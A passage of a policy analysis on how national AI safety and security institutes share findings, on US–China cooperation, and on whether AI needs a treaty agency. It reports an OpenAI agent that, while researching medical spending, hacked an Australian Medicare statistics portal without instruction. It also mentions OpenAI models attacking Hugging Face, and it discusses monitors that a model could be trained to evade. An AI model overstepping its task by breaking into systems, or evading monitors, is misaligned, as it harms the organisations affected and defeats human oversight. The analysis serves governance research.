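The following case is invented. Under a voluntary agreement, the American centre tests an unreleased model in a classified setting. In an uplift study, novices using the model complete several difficult steps towards making a dangerous pathogen far more often than novices using a search engine. Government biologists confirm that the model's advice is sound. The developer plans to release the model in six weeks.

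Different parts of this finding are sensitive for different reasons. The model's name and its test scores are commercially confidential. The questions and answers could help someone make a weapon. The biologists' explanation of why the answers are correct is classified. The bare conclusion, that a forthcoming model gives serious uplift, is the easiest part to share.

The developer needs to see the test results first, because it can strengthen the safeguards or postpone the launch. The centre gives it the results and as much of the biology as the developer's staff are cleared to see. The centre cannot order a delay, though the White House could press for one.

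Britain is in the best position of the other nine members. It can receive the classified parts through Five Eyes, and its institute has experience testing models in biology. But the institute's staff would need the model itself to repeat the study. The developer might agree to share it, but the White House might want American agencies to prepare first.

Canada and Australia can receive the same secret reports if the United States decides that they need them. Britain cannot forward the reports without US permission, even to Canada under their new partnership, because the United States originated them. Canadian and Australian staff would have no access to the model and so could not check the finding themselves, but their health services could start preparing based on the conclusion alone.

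**The European Union** has the strongest legal powers but may be told very little. The AI Office could respond to the finding by restricting the model's sale, so the American centre, which has a duty to resist burdensome foreign regulation, would have a reason to withhold it. The AI Office might have a better chance of finding the problem itself after the developer gives the Commission early notice.

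France, Japan and South Korea are military allies of the United States, so Washington could inform their governments in confidence. The message would probably go to defence or intelligence officials, who might not pass it on to the AI institute. It would reach France's institute, INESIA, most easily, because the defence secretariat helps to run it.

Singapore and Kenya would probably hear last, perhaps only when the developer published its own safety results at launch. Singapore's institute has plenty of testing experience, but a university hosts it and the country is outside Five Eyes. Kenya didn't name an institute in the joint tests, so the Americans might not know whom to contact.

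The model could nevertheless go on sale in all these countries on the same day. The centre could therefore send all ten members a warning without the sensitive parts. For example, the centre could tell them that a general-purpose model due within two months is likely to help novices with dangerous biology, and advise governments to check how companies that make DNA to order screen their customers.

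Recipients of such a warning might guess which company built the model, since few companies could. Thurnherr cautions that an estimate of a model's potential for misuse could encourage someone to try to steal the model. Recipients might also ignore a warning that came without evidence. They would have more reason to trust it if the members had agreed beforehand on what counts as "serious" uplift, which they could do without exchanging secrets.

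The warning would still be useful even if the developer cancelled the release. The best Chinese open-weight models have been only months behind American ones, so anyone might soon be able to download a model with similar abilities.

### Does a narrower remit help cooperation?

Concentrating on misuse may make it easier for governments to agree. Nearly all of them want to stop terrorists from making biological weapons and criminals from emptying bank accounts. They disagree much more about what counts as bias and where the limits of free speech should be, so institutes that leave those questions alone have less to argue about. Transformer made a similar point about American politics when it welcomed the British renaming.

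Governments guard some of their work on misuse more closely than any of the institutes' other work. Tests for bias, privacy leaks or errors in less common languages rarely involve secrets, so an institute that drops these tests loses some of the work that is easiest to share.

The Network's record mostly supports this second view, because its joint tests left out biological and chemical weapons, the dangers its members probably agree on most. *Frontier AI Auditing* also finds that governments increasingly run their own evaluations, often specialising in risks that match their national priorities and security expertise. But the joint tests did cover fraud and hacking, which are also forms of misuse, so all ten members can still do some work together under a narrow remit.

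Narrowing the shared work to security probably hurts the smaller members more. Kenyan reviewers could judge models' answers in Kiswahili better than reviewers in London or Washington, but Kenya has no similar advantage in testing for weapons. People outside government may also lose influence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the British renaming removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope, which left the people affected by AI with fewer ways to challenge the institute's work.

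Critics can exaggerate how much the renamings changed, though. Even before them, some analysts complained that the earliest institutes neglected fairness and bias, according to IAPS. Research on bias is also hard to share for political reasons, even when it contains no secrets. An administration that objects to "ideological bias" at home is unlikely to let a group of foreign governments define the term. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) describes a sharp turn in British policy away from AI safety and towards American priorities. That fairly described the announcements of early 2025, but Britain has since become the Network's coordinator, and its institute has expanded its work on loss of control.

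Since the renamings, sensitive cooperation has mostly taken place in smaller groups, such as the Five Eyes agencies or Britain and Canada, while the ten members have concentrated on methods. Loss of control is an exception because it is as serious as the other security risks, yet the institutes can share most of the research on it with everyone. An institute that narrowed its remit to misuse would have to give up that work.

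## Can rival states cooperate through security bodies?

Nearly all the cooperation described so far is among friendly governments. China, whose companies build the best open-weight models, has never belonged to the Network, and the American centre has a duty to look for faults in Chinese systems. Yet in September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. Their presidents and economic officials negotiated the agreement, and it is unclear whether the bodies that test AI models will take part.

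### An awkward partner

The American centre's duties include searching adversaries' models for backdoors and tracking competition with China. A Chinese developer that gave it an unreleased model would be giving evidence to the Commerce Department, which also controls exports of advanced chips. On 16 November 2026 the department further restricted China's access to these chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

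The centre can do much of its work without developers' help. For example, its staff downloaded the models from DeepSeek and Z.ai and tested them independently. But they can learn little from a downloaded model about how its developer trained it, or whether anything went wrong before release. Only developers can supply that information, and they have little reason to give it to an agency that treats them as adversaries.

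Chinese companies are wary of American officials in general. In July 2026 several refused to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). The visit coincided with American accusations that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had improperly used Anthropic's models. That month, former American officials defended new AI talks with China by arguing that they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a good argument for an American audience, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

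Britain's institute is a slightly easier partner, because ministers told it to test models from any country and gave it no duty to track rivals. But Kyle promised to share its results with allies, and some of its information is now shared through Five Eyes channels. A Chinese developer would have to assume that anything it told the institute could reach the American government.

China was already outside the Network when the British and American institutes were renamed, so the new names did not exclude it. Elmgren and Guest raised its absence in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* when the Network first met in November 2024, and Adan and colleagues discussed possibly including it at about the same time. The American centre's mandate of June 2025 made China's inclusion much less likely, because it added assessing adversaries to the centre's job.

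Most other countries outside the Network are not adversaries of its members, but the Network has admitted no new countries, and a member that concentrates on secret tests has less to offer a country that lacks clearance to see the results.

### China's counterpart

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, the same month Kyle renamed the British institute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls it China's "self-described counterpart" to the AI safety institutes. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University research project, interpreted the launch as a bid for a place in international discussions after the Network had left China out.

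The association is a network of existing organisations. Tsinghua University, one of the founders, lists eight:

- two universities, Tsinghua and Peking;
- four research institutes: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- two bodies that advise on technology policy: the China Center for Information Industry Development and CAICT, an academy for information and communications technology.

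Like CnAISDA, France's INESIA borrows its staff and expertise from its members, but INESIA answers to two parts of the French government. CnAISDA has strong researchers, but its connection to anyone who can act on their findings is less obvious. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* similarly says that the association has leading experts but faces obstacles to turning its ambition into influence.

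Its Chinese name translates literally as "China AI Development and *Anquan* Research Network", where *anquan* can mean either safety or security. The English name instead puts "safety" first, which suits a body that wants to talk to foreign safety institutes.

CnAISDA may not remain the main contact for foreigners. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a world AI organisation that China was then planning would replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. China set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in 2026. If the prediction is right, the Network's members would be dealing with an international organisation that China founded, which they might find harder to accept than an exchange with Chinese scientists.

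### Threats that both governments face

Rival states have a reason to cooperate because a government cannot protect itself from AI risks by managing only its own companies. Terrorists can download a model published in any country, and an AI agent that escapes in Beijing could do damage in Chicago.

Rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. More recently, the United States and China agreed to work together against money laundering through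 cryptocurrency.

This argument is stronger for loss of control than for misuse. Both governments want to stop a terrorist from making a pathogen, but they disagree about cyberattacks, because each suspects the other of carrying them out. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models and keeping America's technological lead is the best defence. No government wants its own AI systems to disobey it, although one might still accept that risk to stay ahead.

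In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) notes that China has nearly 1,000 large language models and that Beijing's own safety framework warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI. She argues that the two countries should slow the race and let companies and researchers exchange safety information directly. This would avoid some of the distrust between governments, but a company would still need to know that its own government allowed it.

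### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay under the name Qing Yuan titled *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan adds that such risks cross borders quickly and that no country can contain them alone.

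*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. It also gives reasons for caution. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, the essay does not call for slower development, and the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. But the journal's website repeated the warning word for word eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), a shorter piece on the challenges of governance.

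The site had already taken up the subject in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, when it published a commentary by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong described loss of control as a real risk but noted that some experts think the fear is exaggerated. He blamed the attack partly on American policy, which he said follows the market and pays too little attention to safety. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same dangers that worry American researchers.

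Qing Yuan's account of misuse would also sound familiar in London or Washington. The essay describes criminals using AI to attack water and electricity systems in several cities in 2026. It also describes flaws in widely used open-source models that harmed companies in dozens of countries, and how conflicting rules on disclosing vulnerabilities delayed the response.

But Qing Yuan's essay criticises unnamed countries for treating too much of AI as a security matter, imposing export controls, and forming small clubs outside the UN. Qing Yuan asks governments to oppose stretching the concept of national security and placing one country's security above another's. Zhong had used almost the same words in July. Neither writer mentions the British or American institute, but the American one belongs to a group of ten and assesses adversaries' models, which closely fits the complaint.

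China also uses these complaints to attract countries that the Network has left out. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. The essay presents the new organisation in Shanghai as a response to the developing world's demands. A government that cannot join the Network may find that offer attractive, even if it disagrees with Chinese policy.

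Qing Yuan proposes building trust by starting with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. This is realistic diplomacy, but it postpones dealing with the danger that makes the essay remarkable. Two governments could cooperate on flood forecasts for years without either learning how the other contains its AI agents.

### US–China contact in 2026

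The United States and China had already held one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety.

Economic officials did much of the preparation. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York in September, and eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that their teams discussed a channel for AI concerns. China's state media described the AI talks as part of wider trade consultations (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). Linking AI to trade brought in officials whom both presidents trust, but it could let the next tariff dispute disrupt the AI talks.

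During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two sides agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match almost word for word except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

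On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). The American centre works on this subject, so its staff would be the obvious people to send. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

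If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese company's servers in July instead of Hugging Face's, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the break-in was an American attack or an accident. A prompt warning could help prevent retaliation. But the sender would have to admit a failure to its main rival, and the recipient would have to believe an explanation that a real attacker could also give. Without an agreed threshold for sending a warning, officials may be tempted to wait until they understand the incident, when a warning would be much less useful.

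Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". In September he had been reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military actions that use AI. That agreement would cover much more than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs. It is unclear whether the two sides have begun to exchange testing practices.

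### Which research can rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues offer a more systematic way to choose subjects for cooperation. They ask four questions about any proposed joint research:

- Could it advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide?
- Could it help a rival catch up or move ahead?
- Could it reveal other sensitive information, such as how a country protects its power grid?
- Could it give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by putting a backdoor in shared software?

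They then apply these questions to four areas of research. The table shows how serious they judged each risk to be.

| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps a rival | Reveals sensitive information | Creates opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
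| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification research develops ways to check claims, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. It suits rivals because they can agree beforehand on what a check will reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. However, an inspector in a data centre might also learn about its security, or one partner might build a hidden means of faking compliance into the verification method. Developing the methods in public and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce the second risk.

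Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a framework for deciding when a model is too risky to release. They mostly record what everyone already knows, so sharing them reveals little. The researchers acknowledge that governments and companies often try to shape standards to their advantage. This is hard to avoid because the American centre has instructions to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards.

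Shared infrastructure includes computers and software. A partner could use a computing cluster meant for safety research to build something harmful, though basic testing software such as Britain's Inspect carries much less risk. Cooperating on evaluations is difficult because the methods that bring out a model's best performance in a test can also improve it in use, and because tests on weapons and cyberattacks depend on specialist knowledge.

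None of the ratings is worse than "moderate", and the researchers say that governments should not avoid the two harder areas altogether. They did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so a low rating means only that a subject is fairly safe to share. They also left out most of the politics. They suggest, for example, that rivals could jointly test whether models produce false or biased content, because this reveals few secrets. But the American centre already tests Chinese models for agreement with the Communist Party's positions, and the two countries' governments would struggle to agree on which answers are false.

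### Testing for misuse

Tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon are poor candidates for cooperation between rival states. The testers would have to show a rival which steps in making the weapon are difficult and how to get a model to explain them. A government that wanted a model with that ability could also use the test as a target. If the partners tested an unreleased model together, each would gain access that it could abuse.

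Cyber tests have the same problems, and the most realistic ones may also describe a country's own networks. American officials were unwilling to let even Britain see new models before they had secured American systems, so they are very unlikely to let China do so.

Rivals could still agree on a protocol without sharing the tests. For instance, both governments could require developers to check whether a model would seriously help someone make a biological weapon before publishing its weights, and each could use its own secret questions. They could also agree on which general kinds of result should delay a release. Neither could confirm that the other's tests were good, but this would be better than no common expectation, particularly because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

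### Research on loss of control

Bucknall and colleagues do not rate loss-of-control research separately, but much of it seems easier to share. They say rivals could evaluate the systems that monitor and control AI without the same risks as evaluating the models themselves. They also suggest a state could share a technique that reliably stops an AI system from copying or improving itself without approval, provided it reveals no commercial or military secrets.

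Such a technique resembles a permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon, because each side benefits if the other has it. But unlike the lock, which does not make the explosion any bigger, a method that makes an AI agent more obedient can also make it more useful. The researchers give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its training and makes models safer while also improving their performance. A government that is ahead in AI might therefore hesitate to share its best alignment methods, even though it would be safer if its rival's systems were under control.

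Containment and incident reports are better places to start. Researchers can describe how they isolate an agent and watch for escape attempts, and what warning signs they missed, without making anyone's model more capable. They may need to keep some monitoring methods private, since a partner who knew exactly how a monitor worked could train a model to evade it.

American and Chinese scientists already have the contacts to cooperate. They write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans working on AI safety. CnAISDA's universities could extend that work without handling state secrets. They might find an ordinary American university an easier partner than a centre that has to assess adversaries.

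### Channels that already include China

The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, gives governments a common summary of the published evidence. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, took part in the interim edition of May 2024, as did the EU and the UN. The report's secretariat is in the British institute, so a body with "security" in its name supports one of the few official projects on AI risk that includes both rivals. The project works because its writers rely on public research and do not need anyone's secrets. But this also means they cannot determine what an unreleased model can do. They make no policy recommendations, and a long report can become outdated when models improve within months.

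The UN has its own scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. A UN advisory body had proposed the panel in 2024, recommending that it report annually on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel can reach many governments that belong to neither the Network nor any intelligence partnership, and China regards the UN as the proper place for such work. But it has no power to inspect companies or obtain models, and its mandate excludes military AI, the subject on which Trump and Xi reached their clearest agreement. Its work also overlaps with Bengio's report, though a government that distrusts a project with a British secretariat may trust a UN panel more. Bucknall and colleagues see both kinds of review as a good way for rivals to build a common understanding, but warn that national interests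 could distort them.

The Singapore Consensus is more useful for choosing what to study next. Researchers from China and the United States attended the 2025 conference in Singapore that produced the first version. The consensus divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems once they are in use. Singapore is a convenient host because its institute belongs to the Network but the country is outside Five Eyes. The consensus can help laboratories in rival countries work on the same problems and compare their findings, but it cannot oblige anyone to fund the research or publish the results.

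## Which tasks would need an international agency?

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 rests on two matching statements. Either government could stop using it without breaking a treaty, and the Network's members are just as free to withhold information. This freedom does little harm for many tasks, but a government has reason to stay quiet if its companies have caused an accident abroad, and even more reason if it has broken a promise. Warning other countries and checking that promises are kept are therefore the tasks that most need a binding agreement. Checking also needs inspectors who do not work for the government they are inspecting.

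### An agency and a network

States create an international agency by treaty. It has its own staff, who answer to the organisation rather than to their home governments, and a budget that members must contribute to. Members usually accept duties when they join, such as reporting certain events or letting inspectors in.

The Network has no treaty. Its work is done by staff of the national institutes, who still work for their own governments, and Britain can coordinate the members but not instruct them. This arrangement made the Network quick to set up. Its members first met six months after the Seoul summit, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it.

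An international body can sometimes get governments to follow its rules without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, has no founding treaty, and its recommendations are not legally binding. But its members review one another's laws and publish lists of countries that fall short, which makes banks warier of doing business there. Most governments comply. AI institutes could try something similar, but the lists work because the largest economies act on them, and the United States, the largest AI power, has told its own centre to resist foreign rules.

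A treaty can also impose duties without creating an organisation. Some of the proposals for an "AI agency" really need only the treaty.

### What researchers want an agency to do

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), some of them at Google DeepMind, gave the best-known list of options in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They described four possible bodies:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, which would build expert agreement on what AI can do and how dangerous it is, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming;
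- an Advanced AI Governance Organisation, which would set safety standards, help countries adopt them, and perhaps monitor whether they comply;
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would develop or buy advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it;
- an AI Safety Project, which would bring leading researchers together and supply them with computing power and access to models.

The commission and the safety research project could operate without imposing duties on anyone. Bengio's report and the UN panel already do some of the commission's work, and national institutes pay for some of the research. The governance organisation would most resemble the IAEA. Ho and colleagues doubted whether it could write standards fast enough to keep up with the technology, and whether the most important countries would join.

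Later proposals are more detailed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency that would monitor national systems of regulation, so it would not have to supervise every company. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton argues that AI agreements will need verification, as nuclear agreements did, and that the British institute should begin by joining existing projects. The writer discloses that they run a company that develops verification technology.

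Emergencies have also received more attention since 2023. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) consider how a crisis could lead governments to cooperate when ordinary diplomacy has failed. Chatham House, the London think tank that published the paper, proposes that governments negotiate the text of an emergency treaty in advance. They could leave enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until they decide whether to bring it into force. This would let governments make a start, but they might then have to settle the hardest questions during the emergency.

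Chatham House also suggests using existing arrangements. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators from the major economies, has procedures for coordinating in a crisis and could extend them to a financial shock caused by AI. This would not help with an AI agent that attacked hospitals, but it would avoid the need for a new organisation.

The table separates what a voluntary network can do about each of these functions from what it cannot.

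| Function | What a network can do | What a treaty or agency would add |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Summarise published evidence | Unpublished evidence, if members had to supply it |
| Standards | Agree on methods and recommend them | A duty to put them into national law |
| Incident notification | Pass on what members choose to share | A duty to warn, with a deadline |
| Verification | Compare the results of voluntary tests | A right of entry for outside inspectors |
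| Emergency coordination | Hold exercises and keep lists of contacts | Responsibilities that states have accepted in advance |

### How nuclear governance divides the work

Most proposals for an AI agency refer to the IAEA, but it has very different powers in three areas: safety, safeguards and security.

Nuclear safety means preventing accidents and limiting the harm from radiation. The IAEA writes safety standards, which each country can choose to put into its own law. The standards bind the agency's own operations and projects that it assists, but not power stations in general. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, members with nuclear power stations have to report on their safety and answer questions from other members, but the convention sets no penalties. National regulators license reactors and can shut them down.

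Nuclear safeguards are inspections to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to make weapons. IAEA inspectors count the material, install cameras and seals, and compare what they find with a country's own accounts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept these inspections. If the inspectors find a violation, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

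Nuclear security means stopping thieves, terrorists and saboteurs. Under IAEA guidance, responsibility for it rests entirely with each state. The agency publishes advice, trains staff, and sends experts to review a country's protection if the government invites them. There is a binding convention on physical protection, but it has no inspectors, and governments decide how to guard their own sites. They have a good reason to keep this arrangement, because a detailed description of a reactor's guards and locks would help anyone planning to break in.

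### Does calling a risk "security" keep it national?

The nuclear example suggests that Kyle and Lutnick made an international agency less likely by describing AI risk as a matter of security. A government can argue that it should handle security risks itself and take advice from abroad only when it wants to. The secrecy that limits sharing among the institutes also supports this view.

But nuclear inspections are the most intrusive part of international nuclear oversight, and states accept them for reasons of security. A government lets inspectors into its own plants because it wants them in its neighbours' plants too. The source of the threat matters more than whether the work is labelled "security". A government wants to keep its defences against thieves secret, but when another government might be cheating, it needs evidence it can believe because neither side will take the other's word.

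AI risks divide in much the same way. Protecting a model's weights from theft and testing whether a model could help a terrorist are both close to nuclear security. They involve details that would help an attacker, so they will probably stay national. An agreement between governments to limit what they build, such as a cap on computing power, would be closer to safeguards and worth little without inspectors. Loss of control is mostly a safety problem, where common standards are useful and secrecy has fewer advantages.

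RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from a London defence think tank, argues that governance focused on security risks may be more practical than the summits' broad agenda, and that other countries could help bridge the gap between the major powers. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from a Geneva foundation that trains officials and diplomats, finds some basis for this in existing rules. It describes an instinct shared across otherwise different systems that someone should test a model for four specific dangers before its release. It predicts that some of those tests will remain classified, while scientists standardise others for open use. A security agenda may therefore help governments agree on which dangers matter, even if they carry out the most sensitive tests alone.

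One serious weakness of the comparison with nuclear inspections is that IAEA inspectors monitor a physical material they can measure. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and plutonium is hard to make and leaves traces. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but a model is a file that someone can copy, and its abilities may change with better software on the same machines.

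The second problem with the nuclear comparison is political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries, including the United States and China, to keep nuclear weapons, and those five accept inspections only on terms they choose. The United States and China are also the two countries that others would most want to inspect for AI. Other countries' acceptance of nuclear safeguards is therefore poor evidence that these two would agree to AI inspections.

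The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent. It applies the same rules to all its members, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants in both the United States and China. To protect its trade secrets, a plant can shield equipment and papers unrelated to the inspection. Congress did allow the President to refuse an inspection on grounds of national security. Even so, the United States has accepted foreign inspectors in American companies when it thought the security gains were large enough.

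### The Medicare breach

A real case illustrates the need for a duty to warn. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it hacked the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved public and non-public data. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to July, but the tabled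 documents and OpenAI's apology place it in June.

The damage was small. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the information was not particularly sensitive and had since become public. He was worried because nobody had asked the agent to break in. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* describes it as the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent getting into a government website without human instruction.

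It took 92 days for the news to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The delay had three parts.

| Period in 2026 | Days | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew, but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia had an email, but the Prime Minister's office and the institute did not know |

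OpenAI's security team found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and had documented it by 12 August. The company took four more weeks to send a warning, and sent it to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia did not see the email for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and took several more days to inform the rest of the government.

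Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public in New York on 23 September, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The heads of several AI companies, including Altman, had gone to the UN that day to ask for some form of regulation.

### Why neither institute gave a warning

Australia was about as well connected as a country could be. It belonged to the Network and to Five Eyes and had its own AI Safety Institute, but none of this helped. It is not known whether the British institute or the American centre had heard about the breach before September, but neither had a duty to discover it or to tell Australia.

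The British institute has access only to what developers choose to supply. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the breach occurred while the company was training an internal model without the safeguards it applies to public products. A test before release would therefore have come too late to prevent the breach.

The American centre was closer to OpenAI, and the Department of Commerce had called it the industry's main point of contact in the government, but only for testing and joint research. None of the centre's six duties includes collecting reports of accidents or warning other countries about them. Its one duty towards foreign governments is to represent American interests, and an official who took that literally might hesitate to tell an ally that an American company had broken into the ally's systems.

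The focus on deliberate misuse made a warning even less likely, because no criminal or foreign state was behind the breach for an analyst to detect. The Seoul statement had also suggested monitoring incidents, but the Network's members had never created a procedure for it.

### What a duty to notify would have required

After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It covers accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, and that could affect safety in another country. The state where the accident occurs must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then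 supply the information others need to limit the harm. Each member also names a contact point available at all hours, and the IAEA passes the warning on to the other members.

A similar convention for AI would have placed the duty on the US government, not on OpenAI. The government could have reported only the incidents it knew about, so the convention would have worked only if American law also required companies to report incidents to it. Some laws of this kind exist. According to GCSP, California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", New York's RAISE Act gives them about 72 hours to report, and Chinese rules require rapid reporting of serious incidents.

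If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of 12 August, and the US government had passed the report on at once, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. A contact point staffed around the clock could also have prevented most of the nine-day delay within the Australian government.

The first 54 days of the delay are harder to shorten, because a duty to notify only helps once someone has noticed the problem. Swedish instruments could detect Soviet radiation, whereas Australian agencies missed the intrusion into their own portal, and the government's inquiry is looking into why. To detect such problems sooner, developers would have to watch their agents more closely during training, which calls for a safety standard and someone to check that companies follow it.

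A convention would also need the right threshold. A close copy of the 1986 text, limited to accidents with significant effects in another country, might not have covered the Medicare breach, since the data were harmless. California's law, as signed in 2025, has the same weakness because it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It would be better to base the threshold on the kind of event, such as an agent entering a foreign government's systems without permission, whatever it found there.

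With a low threshold, a company that reviews billions of runs may have to report a great many trivial cases. Nuclear regulators deal with this problem by rating events from 0 to 7 and treating only the higher ratings as urgent. An AI convention could likewise require immediate warnings for a few kinds of incident and a periodic summary of the rest.

Most of these tasks need a treaty more than an agency. The United States could have warned Australia directly. But an agency could pass the same warning to a government that lacks an AI institute or close ties to Washington, and it could notice when AI agents from several companies were failing in similar ways.

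OpenAI has since apologised and, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), offered to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents, malicious or not. Albanese used the case to argue for global safeguards, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026), and his government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. An Australian law could bind companies that do business in Australia, but it would have more trouble reaching a training run on servers in the United States. A convention would be most useful for training runs like that.

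### The work that security missions leave out

If the institutes concentrate on adversaries, other bodies have to handle bias, ordinary accidents and binding rules. Existing bodies do part of the work in each of these areas.

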